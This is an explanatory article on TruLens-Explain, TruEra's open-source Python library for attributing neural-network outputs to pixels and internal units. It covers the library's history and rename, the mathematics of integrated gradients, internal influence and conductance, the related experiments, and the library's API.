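# TruLens, TruEra's open-source library for explaining neural networks

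## What TruLens was, where it came from and what became of it

TruLens is an open-source Python library for explaining the outputs of neural networks. TruEra, a company in Redwood City, California, that sold software for testing and monitoring machine-learning models, released it in August 2021. A user gives the library a trained network and picks one of its outputs, such as an image classifier's score for the label "dog". The library then calculates how much each pixel, or each unit inside the network, contributed to that score. Techniques that calculate the contributions of inputs or internal units are called attribution methods.

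Most people who encounter the name TruLens today find a different program. In 2023 TruEra released TruLens-Eval, a tool for evaluating applications built on large language models, and the original library became TruLens-Explain. The evaluation tool was renamed TruLens in August 2024. By November 2026, `pip install trulens` fetched version 2.16.0 of that tool from PyPI, the public Python package index. It records each step of an AI agent's work and uses language models to grade the steps.

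For a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents, TruLens-Eval checks whether the passages the chatbot retrieved are relevant to the question and whether they support the answer. It needs only the text that passes through the application, so it can do this even for a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. TruLens-Explain analyzes the network itself. Its methods use gradients, so the user needs the model's code and weights, which companies that sell access to closed models do not provide.

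### Gradients, saliency maps and integrated gradients

A neural network is a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight learnt in training, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. There are millions of weights in between, so nobody can tell by inspecting them why a photograph scored high for "dog".

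One way to explain a network's score for a label, $F$, is to compute its gradient with respect to the pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The partial derivative $\partial F / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter and every other pixel stays the same. The gradient is the list of these rates, one per pixel. PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, the three frameworks that TruLens supports, all compute gradients because training a network requires them at every step. An explanation that uses a single gradient therefore takes little more computation than running the model.

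A saliency map is the gradient at one input. Software usually draws it as a picture, with bright spots where a small change to a pixel would move the score most. A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Once a classifier has plenty of evidence for "dog", the score levels off, and making the ears a little fainter may change nothing. The gradient at the ears is then close to zero, even if the ears did much to raise the score. The numbers in a saliency map are sensitivities and don't add up to a meaningful total, so a user can't tell from them what share of the score belongs to the ears.

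Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, addresses both complaints. It starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that should contain no evidence, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the distance that the pixel travelled:

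$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the line, 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of evenly spaced points. Because the line passes through the region where the score was still rising, features whose gradient is near zero at the input still get credit for their effect in that region.

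The attributions also satisfy a requirement known as completeness. They add up to the change in the output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At any point on the line, the rate at which $F$ changes with $\alpha$ is the sum, over all pixels, of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative for pixel $i$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in $F$, and each pixel's part of the integral is its attribution, so the attributions add up to the total change. Users can also use completeness to check their results. If the sum of the computed attributions is far from that change, they have averaged over too few points.

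It does not show that the division is the right one. Many different sets of numbers add up to the same total, and another baseline will generally produce a different set. The formula also gives zero to any pixel whose value equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, a dog's black fur gets no credit, however much the classifier relied on it. An integrated-gradients explanation always accounts for the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, so it depends on which baseline is chosen.

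### From a research paper to a company's library

TruLens offers integrated gradients and saliency maps, but its core measure, internal influence, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Klas Leino, Shayak Sen, Anupam Datta, Matt Fredrikson and Linyi Li proposed it in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, published at the IEEE International Test Conference in 2018. Internal influence averages gradients for units at any layer, not just the input. Their group, which publishes its code on GitHub as cmu-transparency, released a small library, lib-attribution, for Keras models running on TensorFlow or an older framework, Theano.

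That code was little more than a companion to the paper. In the README of *lib-attribution*, the maintainers describe the repository as "outdated and unmaintained", warn that the code may not work, and direct readers to TruLens for a maintained version. That advice is less useful now, because a search for TruLens turns up the evaluation tool first.

TruEra developed the successor in late 2020 and the first half of 2021. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of TruEra's GitHub repository to 2 November 2020. The library seems to have been called Netlens at first. TruEra's PyPI account still holds version 0.0.1 of a package with that name, and its description matches that of the early TruLens package almost word for word, including a setting named `NETLENS_BACKEND` in one and `TRULENS_BACKEND` in the other. Both descriptions present internal influence as the library's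 general method and list Keras, PyTorch and TensorFlow, so TruEra had the main design in place before it announced the library. TruEra (2021) deposited version 0.0.7 in the research archive Zenodo on 2 July.

The public announcement followed on 10 August. TruEra (2021) promised free software with documentation and a developer community, and one consistent way of explaining models across the three frameworks. It emphasised explanations of a network's inner units, which would show, for example, which visual concepts a face-recognition model uses to identify a person or a radiology model uses to identify a medical condition. It also listed methods from other research groups that the library would support, including saliency maps, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of an input, each with random noise added.

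Datta and Sen had by then co-founded TruEra, where Datta was president and chief scientist and Sen was chief technology officer. Datta presented TruLens as the product of more than eight years of explainability research at the university and the company. Sen connected the release to public worry about image and text recognition, and to the European Commission's recent proposals on regulating AI. The announcement is marketing, and some of its claims go well beyond what a gradient method can deliver. TruEra wrote, for example, that the library could "explain precisely how these models are performing". The only person quoted from outside the company, Fredrikson, who was still at Carnegie Mellon, called TruLens a strong addition for data-science teams, but he was hardly independent, since he had co-written the 2018 paper.

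TruEra wanted to keep some distance between the library and its commercial software. On the TruLens website it acknowledged that it oversaw distribution and helped to organise the community, but said that TruLens "remains an open-source community project, not a TruEra product". This is fair as far as the licence goes, since the code was open to anyone under the permissive MIT licence, but less convincing as an account of who did the work. The project depended on TruEra's continued interest, because the company's staff had written the library and its GitHub account held the repository. When TruEra (2022) archived version 0.13.2 on 6 October of that year, the only affiliation on the record was TruEra.

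### The split and the sale to Snowflake

That interest moved to language models in the spring of 2023. In May, TruEra launched its evaluation tool inside the existing library's repository. In TruLens (2024), a post about the later reorganisation, the maintainers said the tool began as "a hacked-together addition to an existing project", TruLens-Explain. In the repository's README, TruEra introduced the two as separate packages that people could use independently, each with its own folder. At that stage, `pip install trulens` still installed the explanation library, and the evaluation tool was called `trulens-eval`.

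TruEra quickly shifted its effort toward TruLens-Eval. Its *Releases* page shows nine releases of TruLens-Eval between 13 July and 22 September 2023, most with a long list of additions and fixes. It shows one release of TruLens-Explain in that period, on 19 July, with a one-line description of the library and no list of changes.

On 22 May 2024 Snowflake, a large cloud-data company, announced an agreement to acquire TruEra's platform for monitoring AI models and applications. Snowflake said that TruEra's three co-founders, Datta, Sen and the chief executive Will Uppington, would join it along with many of TruEra's engineers. The founders' letter suggests how far the original library had already receded. They thanked the thousands of developers who had adopted TruLens, but described it as the start of the company's expansion into evaluating language models. They did not mention the tool for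 looking inside neural networks that had carried the name for two years before that.

Some weeks after the acquisition, Snowflake reported that it was keeping a promise to leave TruLens open source. The improvements it listed all concerned language-model applications, and it committed to continuing development of the TruLens-Eval package. It made no commitment about TruLens-Explain.

Version 1.0 formally separated TruLens-Eval from TruLens-Explain on 30 August 2024. TruLens-Eval became TruLens and took over the main repository and the package name. The maintainers wrote that they had moved TruLens-Explain to its own repository and that users could install it as `trulens-explain`.

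### Whether anyone can still use the library

The latest release of TruLens-Explain on record is version 0.13.4, which TruEra (2023) archived on Zenodo on 19 July 2023. TruLens' *Release History*, which runs from version 0.28.0 to the reorganisation of version 1.0.0, lists only work on the evaluation tool. It is reasonable to treat the library as dormant, because it has to keep up with three frameworks and has had no known release for more than three years, but neither TruEra nor Snowflake appears to have declared it so.

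The maintainers say they moved the explanation code out of the main repository in August 2024, and the README that Ecosyste.ms copied from that repository in December 2024 covers only the evaluation tool. The new repository's location is unconfirmed, as is the existence of the promised package, `trulens-explain`. In May 2026, PyPI's *TruEra* account page listed 26 projects, including the abandoned `netlens` but not `trulens-explain`, though another account may hold the package.

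Zenodo has an archive of version 0.13.4 of the explanation library, and PyPI still carries version 0.13.3, from when the package name `trulens` belonged to that library. Installing the PyPI copy requires specifying the version, with `pip install trulens==0.13.3`. The old TruLens documentation gives the command without a version number, which now installs the evaluation tool. That installation appears to succeed, but the explanation library's imports then fail.

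It is unknown whether version 0.13.3 runs with current releases of PyTorch and TensorFlow. The installation steps in *Welcome to TruLens!*, TruEra's description accompanying the package, specify Python 3.7 and use TensorFlow 1 as their example. TruEra's website listed minimum versions (PyTorch 1.2, TensorFlow 1.14 or 2.4.1, Keras 2.3) but no maximum. Those minimums date from 2021, and the frameworks have changed a good deal since, so newer versions may not work. Keras is the most likely to cause trouble, because its developers released a rewritten version 3 in November 2023, four months after the last known release of TruLens-Explain. Anyone who needs the library, for instance to reproduce an old result, would be safer using a separate environment with framework versions from the same period.

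## Internal influence: the measure, its axioms and its evidence

Saliency maps and integrated gradients score individual pixels, but the same pixel can be part of a wheel in one photograph and part of the sky in another. In their 2018 paper, Leino and colleagues therefore measured the influence of units deeper in the network, where a single unit may respond to wheels wherever they appear.

### Three choices behind an explanation

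They split the network at a chosen layer. The lower part, $h$, turns an input $x$ into the activations of that layer, $z = h(x)$. The upper part, $g$, turns those activations into the number the user wants to explain, so the whole network is $f = g \circ h$. The influence of unit $j$ is the gradient of $g$ with respect to $z_j$, averaged over a distribution $P$ of inputs:

$$\chi_j^s(f,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\!\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

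Here $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}$ is the average over inputs drawn from $P$, and the superscript $s$ denotes the slice $\langle g,h\rangle$. An influence of 2 means that a small increase in the unit's value, with the rest of its layer held fixed, raises the output by about twice that amount on average.

The user chooses the slice, the quantity of interest $f$ and the distribution of interest $P$. Leino and colleagues illustrated these choices with photographs that VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labels "sports car". They sliced the network at a middle layer and used the "sports car" score as the quantity of interest. For one photograph, the two most influential units responded to the wheel and the side of the car.

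Most cars have those, so the result doesn't explain why the network preferred "sports car" to "convertible". For that question they used a comparative quantity, the difference between the two class scores:

$$f = f_{\text{sports car}} - f_{\text{convertible}}$$

A unit that raises both scores equally has no influence on the difference. The most influential unit now responded to the car's hard top, as one would hope. The demonstration is attractive, but Leino and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not count how often the method picks out a sensible part.

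The distribution $P$ determines which inputs the explanation covers. If $P$ is a single photograph, influence is the gradient at that photograph. If $P$ covers all sports cars, influence describes what the network relies on for the class. If $P$ is spread evenly along the line from a baseline to the input, influence is the average gradient that integrated gradients uses before its final multiplication.

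### The axioms

Many other formulas could rank units, so Leino and colleagues defended theirs by listing properties a measure of influence should have and proving that only the average gradient has them all. They began with the influence of inputs, $\chi_i(f,P)$, and three axioms.

Linear agreement requires that in a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient. If $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, then $\chi_i(f,P)=\alpha_i$.

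Distributional marginality requires that only slopes at points covered by $P$ matter. If two functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ have the same partial derivative for input $i$ at all those points, the input has the same influence on both, so $\chi_i(f_1,P)=\chi_i(f_2,P)$.

Distribution linearity requires that influence over a mixture of distributions is the matching mixture of influences. If $P(x)=\int w(a)P_a(x)\,da$, then $\chi_i(f,P)=\int w(a)\,\chi_i(f,P_a)\,da$.

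The proof is short. Let $P_a$ put all its weight on a single point $a$, and let $c$ be the partial derivative of $f$ for input $i$ at $a$. Now consider the linear function $f'(x)=c\,x_i$. By linear agreement, input $i$ has influence $c$ on $f'$. At $a$, the only point that counts, $f$ and $f'$ have the same partial derivative, so by distributional marginality the input also has influence $c$ on $f$. Any distribution is a mixture of single points, so distribution linearity gives the average gradient:

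$$\chi_i(f,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right]$$

Linear agreement is the most debatable axiom. In a linear model, it makes influence a rate of change, which doesn't depend on how large the input is. For example, in the model $f(x)=3x_1$, the influence of $x_1$ is 3 whether $x_1$ is 0 or 100. Integrated gradients fails this axiom because it gives $3(x_1-x_1')$, where $x_1'$ is the baseline value. Anyone who wants to divide the output into shares will reject linear agreement, and the theorem then doesn't constrain their choice of measure.

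The other two axioms are easier to accept, but they have drawbacks. Leino and colleagues justified distributional marginality by pointing out that networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. The axiom also means that a unit has zero influence if the score is flat at every point in $P$, even if a larger change to the unit would make the score fall sharply. Distribution linearity forces a plain average, in which opposite effects cancel, so a unit that raises the score on half the images and lowers it equally on the other half has zero influence.

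Two further axioms extend the result to hidden units. Under slice invariance, a unit's influence doesn't depend on how the rest of the network is divided. Formally, suppose slices $\langle g_1,h_1\rangle$ and $\langle g_2,h_2\rangle$ both contain unit $j$, that $h_1(x)_j=h_2(x)_j$ for every input $x$, and that the output responds identically in both to any new value of the unit. Then $\chi_j^{s_1}(f,P)=\chi_j^{s_2}(f,P)$.

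The preprocessing axiom applies when the other inputs always determine input $i$, so that $x_i=h_i(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ means all inputs except $i$. Deleting that input from a model $f_1$ and calculating it in an internal unit instead gives a new model, $f_2(x_{-i})=f_1(x_{-i},h_i(x_{-i}))$. The axiom requires the unit to have the same influence in $f_2$ as the input had in $f_1$, so $\chi_i(f_1,P)=\chi_i^s(f_2,P)$.

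To prove the result for a hidden unit, Leino and colleagues constructed a slice that passes every input through unchanged and adds only that unit. The preprocessing axiom lets them treat the unit as another input, whose influence is already known to be the average gradient. Slice invariance then implies that the same result holds for the original slice. They state that these two axioms alone uniquely determine the measure, but a measure that gave zero to every input and every unit would satisfy both, so the theorem also needs the first three axioms.

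### The VGG16 experiments

Leino and colleagues tested whether influential units matter in a real network, which the axioms can't show. They used VGG16 and five randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In the first experiment, the researchers switched off units in the lowest fully connected layer, from the most influential down, and recorded how fast the score of the predicted class fell. For comparison, they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients. The score fell faster when they switched off units. Ranking by average influence over the class, instead of by influence on each photograph, made very little difference for units but a clear difference for pixels.

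The comparison favors internal influence because a pelican can be anywhere in a photograph, so no fixed ranking of pixels could work for a whole class, whichever formula produced it. The experiment supports looking inside the network, but it changed the formula and the layer together, so it doesn't show that internal influence is a better formula than integrated gradients.

The second experiment is more informative. For each class, the researchers kept the units with the most positive and the most negative influence in that layer of 4,096 units, and set the rest to zero. They called the reduced network an "expert" and used it only to decide whether a photograph belonged to the class. For comparison, they built other experts by keeping the units with the highest average activation. The table gives recall, the share of the class's photographs that each version recognised.

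| Class | Original network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, so no version produced a false positive. The best influence experts used less than a quarter of the units, and about 1% was sometimes enough to match the original network. Activation experts needed at least half the units to match it. This is good evidence that influence is better than activation for identifying relevant units, at least in this layer.

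The gain over the original network is less impressive because Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of unit counts and reported the one with the best recall, while the original network had no such tuning. For one class they published the whole grid of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The original network scored .69. Keeping only the 32 most positive units gave .84, keeping 256 gave .65, and the best combination, 512 positive and 512 negative units, gave .94. An expert's quality therefore depends heavily on how many units are kept, which someone has to choose by looking at results.

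The paper doesn't report which photographs were used, or whether the units were chosen on one set and tested on another. The original network's exact F1 score, .685185, is what a classifier gets if it recognises 37 of 71 photographs with no false alarms, and the other F1 scores in the grid also fit a class of 71. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so at least some of the photographs probably came from the training set. These results therefore shouldn't count as a test on held-out data.

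Setting units to zero can also put a network into states that it doesn't normally reach, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mainly replaced units with their average activation. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a model of the fly's visual system, treats replacement by zero, by an average and by a value from another input as distinct causal questions. In its tests, attribution methods ranked important connections highly under any of these interventions, but the sizes of the attributions were meaningful only for the intervention each method was designed for. The VGG16 rankings may therefore be more reliable than any estimate of how much a unit matters.

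### Conductance and the dispute over completeness

A few months after the first version of the 2018 paper appeared, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a rival measure and argued that internal influence can mislead. Sundararajan and Yan had helped to invent integrated gradients, and their new measure, conductance, extends it to hidden units. It counts the part of the integrated-gradients attribution that flows through a unit $y$:

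$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to simplify this, which makes the comparison with internal influence much easier:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \qquad\text{against}\qquad \mathrm{Infl}^y(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,d\alpha$$

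Internal influence and conductance both follow the line from baseline to input. Influence averages the gradient along it, while conductance first multiplies each gradient by how fast the unit is changing. As a result, the conductances in any layer add up to the change in the output, which is not generally true of influences.

Dhamdhere and colleagues gave as a counterexample a network with one hidden unit, $y=-x$, whose output is $y$. The output falls from 0 to −1 between the baseline $x=0$ and the input $x=1$. The unit's conductance is −1, which accounts for the fall, but its internal influence is +1. They called this "highly undesirable" because the unit is the only one in its layer.

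They also compared the measures on Inception, an image classifier, and on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. They switched off filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) one at a time and correlated the drop in the score with each measure. In another test on Inception, they selected filters using 30 photographs per class, trained a simple classifier on them and tested it on 20 others.

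| Measure | Correlation with drop, Inception | Correlation with drop, sentiment | Accuracy with 10 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | .79 | .88 | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| Gradient × activation | .92 | .99 | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | .49 | −.43 | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Activation | .07 | .19 | 48.5% | 60.5% |

Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed Inception's prediction for only 5 of 100 images. With filters chosen by conductance, it took an average of 3.7 to change a prediction.

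Leino and colleagues replied in the published version of their paper that the criticism assumes completeness, an assumption they found "difficult to get behind". Attribution measures how much of the output a unit accounts for, whereas influence measures how sensitive the output is to the unit, and they saw no reason why sensitivities should add up to any particular total. They noted that even in cooperative game theory, which inspired many of these axioms, some accepted measures of a player's power are not complete. They also objected that integrated gradients depends on how the network treats scaled-down images unlike any in its data. They suspected that both kinds of measure would be useful.

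Their argument about the counterexample is stronger, because raising $y$ does raise the output, so +1 is the correct sensitivity. Completeness isn't a neutral requirement either, because it always needs a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that always outputs the same non-zero number. No feature affects the output, so every attribution should be zero, but zeros can't add up to that number. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also found that three claims that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying its axioms were false as stated, though an additional axiom repairs them.

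Dhamdhere and colleagues' experiments are harder for Leino and colleagues to dismiss. Tests that switch units off put internal influence at a disadvantage, because the effect depends on both the gradient and the activation, and internal influence ignores activation. But Leino and colleagues' own VGG16 tests also set units to zero, so they were using influence to answer a question about attribution. They never tried gradient × activation, which might well have beaten it. The filter-selection test is more damaging, because it switches nothing off and uses separate photographs for evaluation, and internal influence still came well behind conductance. This may partly be because Dhamdhere and colleagues seem to have ranked filters from many layers together, where activations can differ in scale, whereas Leino and colleagues ranked units within one layer. That can't explain the sentiment result,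 which came from a single layer.

Conductance, or even gradient × activation, is a safer choice than internal influence for finding which units produced an output. Internal influence suits the narrower question of how a small change to a unit would affect the output.

Later research has largely kept the comparative quantity, as the Carnegie Mellon group did when it turned to language. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the difference between the scores for "is" and "are" to explain why the language model BERT fills a gap with "is". They traced influence along whole paths through the network, and reported that these paths accounted for BERT's behaviour 25% more accurately than earlier layer-by-layer methods, including internal influence.

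Arora and colleagues use the same kind of score difference to study grammar in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They describe conductance as arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. A popular substitute multiplies internal influence, the unit's average gradient along the line from baseline to input, by the unit's total change. In a benchmark for locating the parts of Llama 3.1 responsible for a behaviour, where lower scores are better and random guessing scores .74, this substitute scored .10. A method that uses a single gradient scored .08, so averaging along a line did not help there. Nobody seems to have repeated the direct comparison between conductance and plain internal influence on a modern language model.

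### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Completeness has since been criticized on other grounds. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user who sees only the attributions can tell how a model behaves near an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

They considered methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients qualifies, as does SHAP, another popular method. The user applies some rule to the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly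 ruling it out. For every complete and linear method, and every rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

An attribution that satisfies completeness is no better than a coin toss for telling whether a function rises or falls near an input $x$. With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Bending the function somewhere between those points can produce any difference without changing the function near $x$, so a rising function and a falling one can receive the same attribution. The proof needs a baseline outside the neighbourhood of $x$ and a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are.

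The theorem concerns the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method they tried was near chance on images.

Internal influence is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. When the distribution of interest is a single input, influence is the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. This supports the claim that influence and attribution measure different things.

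The user loses this protection by averaging along a line from a baseline. For input features, integrated gradients is then influence multiplied by $x_i-x_i'$, which the user already knows. Whenever the input differs from the baseline in every feature, the two measures carry the same information, so the impossibility result applies to both. For hidden units the relation is less simple and the theorem does not settle the question, but the average still includes gradients at points far from the input, which may have little bearing on it.

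*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the cruder approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms. The same approach works for a hidden unit, which one can set to a range of values, rerunning the upper part of the network for each. This takes more computation than a gradient but also covers large changes.

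## How the library turns the measure into software

A TruLens user passes the slice, the quantity of interest and the distribution of interest to one Python class, `InternalInfluence`. The code below repeats the comparison of "sports car" with "convertible" from the 2018 paper. It assumes the user has loaded the network as `vgg16` and prepared some photographs as `photos`.

```python
from trulens.nn.attribution import InternalInfluence
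from trulens.nn.models import get_model_wrapper
from trulens.nn.slices import Cut, OutputCut

wrapped = get_model_wrapper(vgg16)

method = InternalInfluence(
    wrapped,
    cuts=(Cut("conv4_1", anchor="out"), OutputCut()),
    qoi=(817, 511),            # sports car against convertible
    doi="point",               # the gradient at each photograph
    multiply_activation=False,
)

influences = method.attributions(photos)
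```

In the usual ImageNet numbering, 817 is "sports car" and 511 is "convertible". Leino and colleagues used the layer `conv4_1`, which has a different name in some copies of VGG16. It has 512 filters, each with a 28 × 28 grid of outputs, so the result contains 401,408 numbers per photograph. To rank the filters, the user still has to combine each filter's 784 numbers into one.

### Wrapping the model

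To compute an influence, a library has to read the values in a hidden layer and get the gradient with respect to them. The frameworks allow this in different ways. PyTorch runs a model as ordinary Python code and doesn't keep most hidden values where a user can reach them, so a library has to attach a function to the layer to capture them. TensorFlow 1 first builds a graph of all the operations, then computes the named parts a user requests. Keras keeps a list of named layers. TruLens puts each model inside a wrapper, an object that has the same functions for every framework, so the developers could write the attribution code once.

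In early versions, users chose the framework by hand. TruEra instructed Keras users to set `TRULENS_BACKEND` before importing the library and then call the `KerasModel` class. A later function, `get_model_wrapper`, selects the wrapper automatically, although users can still override that choice with the `backend` setting.

Several settings in TruLens' *Model Wrappers* still apply to only one framework. Someone with a TensorFlow 1 model has to supply the graph and list its input and output tensors (arrays of numbers, such as a batch of images or a layer's activations). For PyTorch, the wrapper switches the model to evaluation mode by default. Many models turn off random units in training mode, so the same photograph would otherwise get a different explanation on every run.

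The setting most likely to change an explanation concerns the softmax, a function at the end of many classifiers that turns scores, called logits, into probabilities. When a probability is close to 1, small changes in the logits barely affect it, so its gradient is close to zero. A unit can also raise the probability of "sports car" just by lowering the logit for "convertible". Keras users can avoid both problems with `replace_softmax`. Alternatively, users of Keras or PyTorch can name the logit layer and explain its output.

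### Cuts and slices

A cut identifies a layer by name or number and has an anchor, which selects the layer's input or output. The anchor is useful when a framework doesn't list an operation as a layer. For example, if a network joins two sets of features, the user can access the joined set as the input to the next layer. TruLens' *Slices* also describes an optional accessor, a function that extracts part of a layer's values, such as the last step of a sequence.

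The slice in the 2018 paper divides the network once, and its upper part runs to the final output. A TruLens slice has two cuts. The first, `from_cut`, marks the units to explain, and the second, `to_cut`, marks the values from which the library computes the quantity of interest. The second cut can also be inside the network, so the user can explain a hidden unit instead of the prediction.

Leino and colleagues needed both kinds of explanation for their car pictures. They first found the most influential units, then measured the influence of the pixels on each of those units and brightened or darkened the photograph accordingly. In TruLens, the `ChannelMaskVisualizer` class performs the second step.

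### Quantities of interest

TruLens' *Quantities of Interest* lists six ready-made classes:

| Class | Number to explain | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| `MaxClassQoI` | The highest score, whichever label has it | Explaining the network's own choice |
| `ClassQoI` | The score of one chosen label | Explaining the evidence for "car" |
| `ComparativeQoI` | One label's score minus another's | Explaining "sedan" rather than "convertible" |
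| `InternalChannelQoI` | The value of a hidden unit or filter | Finding what a filter responds to |
| `ThresholdQoI` | Outputs above a threshold minus those below it | Separating an object from its background |
| `LambdaQoI` | The result of the user's own function | Anything else |

Users can often skip the class names. The pair `(817, 511)` in the code above is shorthand for a comparative quantity, and users can pass a Python function instead to define a custom one. The function must be differentiable, which rules out quantities that change in jumps, such as whether a prediction is correct. `MaxClassQoI` is convenient for a single photograph but risky for a batch, because the library may explain "sports car" for one photograph and "pelican" for the next.

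### One class behind several methods

A distribution of interest in TruLens is a function that takes one record, such as a photograph, and returns a list of points that all count equally. `InternalInfluence` then works through the same steps for every record:

1. It gets the list of points from the distribution of interest.
2. It runs the network on each point and computes the quantity of interest.
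3. It takes the gradient of that quantity with respect to the units at `from_cut`.
4. It averages the gradients over the points.
5. If `multiply_activation` is on, it multiplies the average by a further term, the activation multiplier.

Step 5 turns influence into attribution by multiplying it, which TruLens' *Distributions of Interest* describes as a move from "influence space" to "attribution space". The multiplier is normally the feature's value, but for the linear distribution it is that value minus the feature's baseline value, as the formula for integrated gradients requires.

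With the first cut at the input, these settings reproduce four familiar methods:

| Method | Distribution of interest | `multiply_activation` |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Point: the record itself | Off |
| Gradient × input | Point: the record itself | On |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian: noisy copies of the record | Off |
| Integrated gradients | Linear: points between baseline and record | On |

The developers of TruLens built attribution methods on a single class, `InternalInfluence`. In the library's *Attribution Methods*, they describe `IntegratedGradients` as essentially an alias for `InternalInfluence` with a linear distribution, 50 points by default and the highest-scoring label as the quantity of interest. `InputAttribution` is the same class with the first cut fixed at the input. Captum, a similar toolkit for PyTorch, also has a class called `InternalInfluence`, but as one of many methods.

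`multiply_activation` is on by default, even in `InternalInfluence`, so that class returns attributions rather than influence unless the user turns the setting off. Someone who wants a saliency map has to do so. The default is reasonable, since gradient × activation did much better than internal influence in the tests in the paper that introduced conductance. But the class name is misleading, and anyone reproducing a published result should check this setting first.

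The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that pixels should stay within the valid range after SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise. `GaussianDoi` has settings for the variance and the number of samples but none for that range. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 requires `var=0.01`, because the setting is a variance. *SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests that the method works by averaging out noise in the gradients, but leaves open whether the sharper pictures have another cause.

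### A worked example

The following function is an illustration, small enough to check by hand:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2+2x_1$$

The input is $(2,3)$, where $f=10$, and the baseline is $(0,0)$, where $f=0$. The partial derivatives are $x_2+2$ and $x_1$.

With the point distribution and no multiplier, the result is the gradient at the input, $(5,2)$. With the multiplier on, it becomes $(5\times2,\;2\times3)=(10,6)$. These add up to 16, although the output is 10, because the calculation counts the 6 contributed by the product $x_1x_2$ twice, once for $x_1$ and once for $x_2$.

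The linear distribution uses the points $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The average gradient is

$$\int_0^1(3\alpha+2,\;2\alpha)\,d\alpha=(3.5,\;1)$$

and multiplying by the distance from the baseline gives $(7,3)$, which adds up to 10. Each input gets half of the product's 6, and $x_1$ also gets the 4 from the term $2x_1$.

A Gaussian distribution around the input gives $(5,2)$ again, apart from sampling error, because the gradient of this function changes at a constant rate and the noise cancels out. SmoothGrad differs from a plain saliency map only where the gradient changes at a varying rate.

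Suppose the user cuts the function at the internal units $z_1=x_1x_2$ and $z_2=x_1$. The upper part is $g(z)=z_1+2z_2$, so the influences are 1 and 2 whichever distribution the user chooses. Multiplying them by the units' values, 6 and 2, gives attributions of 6 and 4. These also add up to 10, but only because $g$ is linear.

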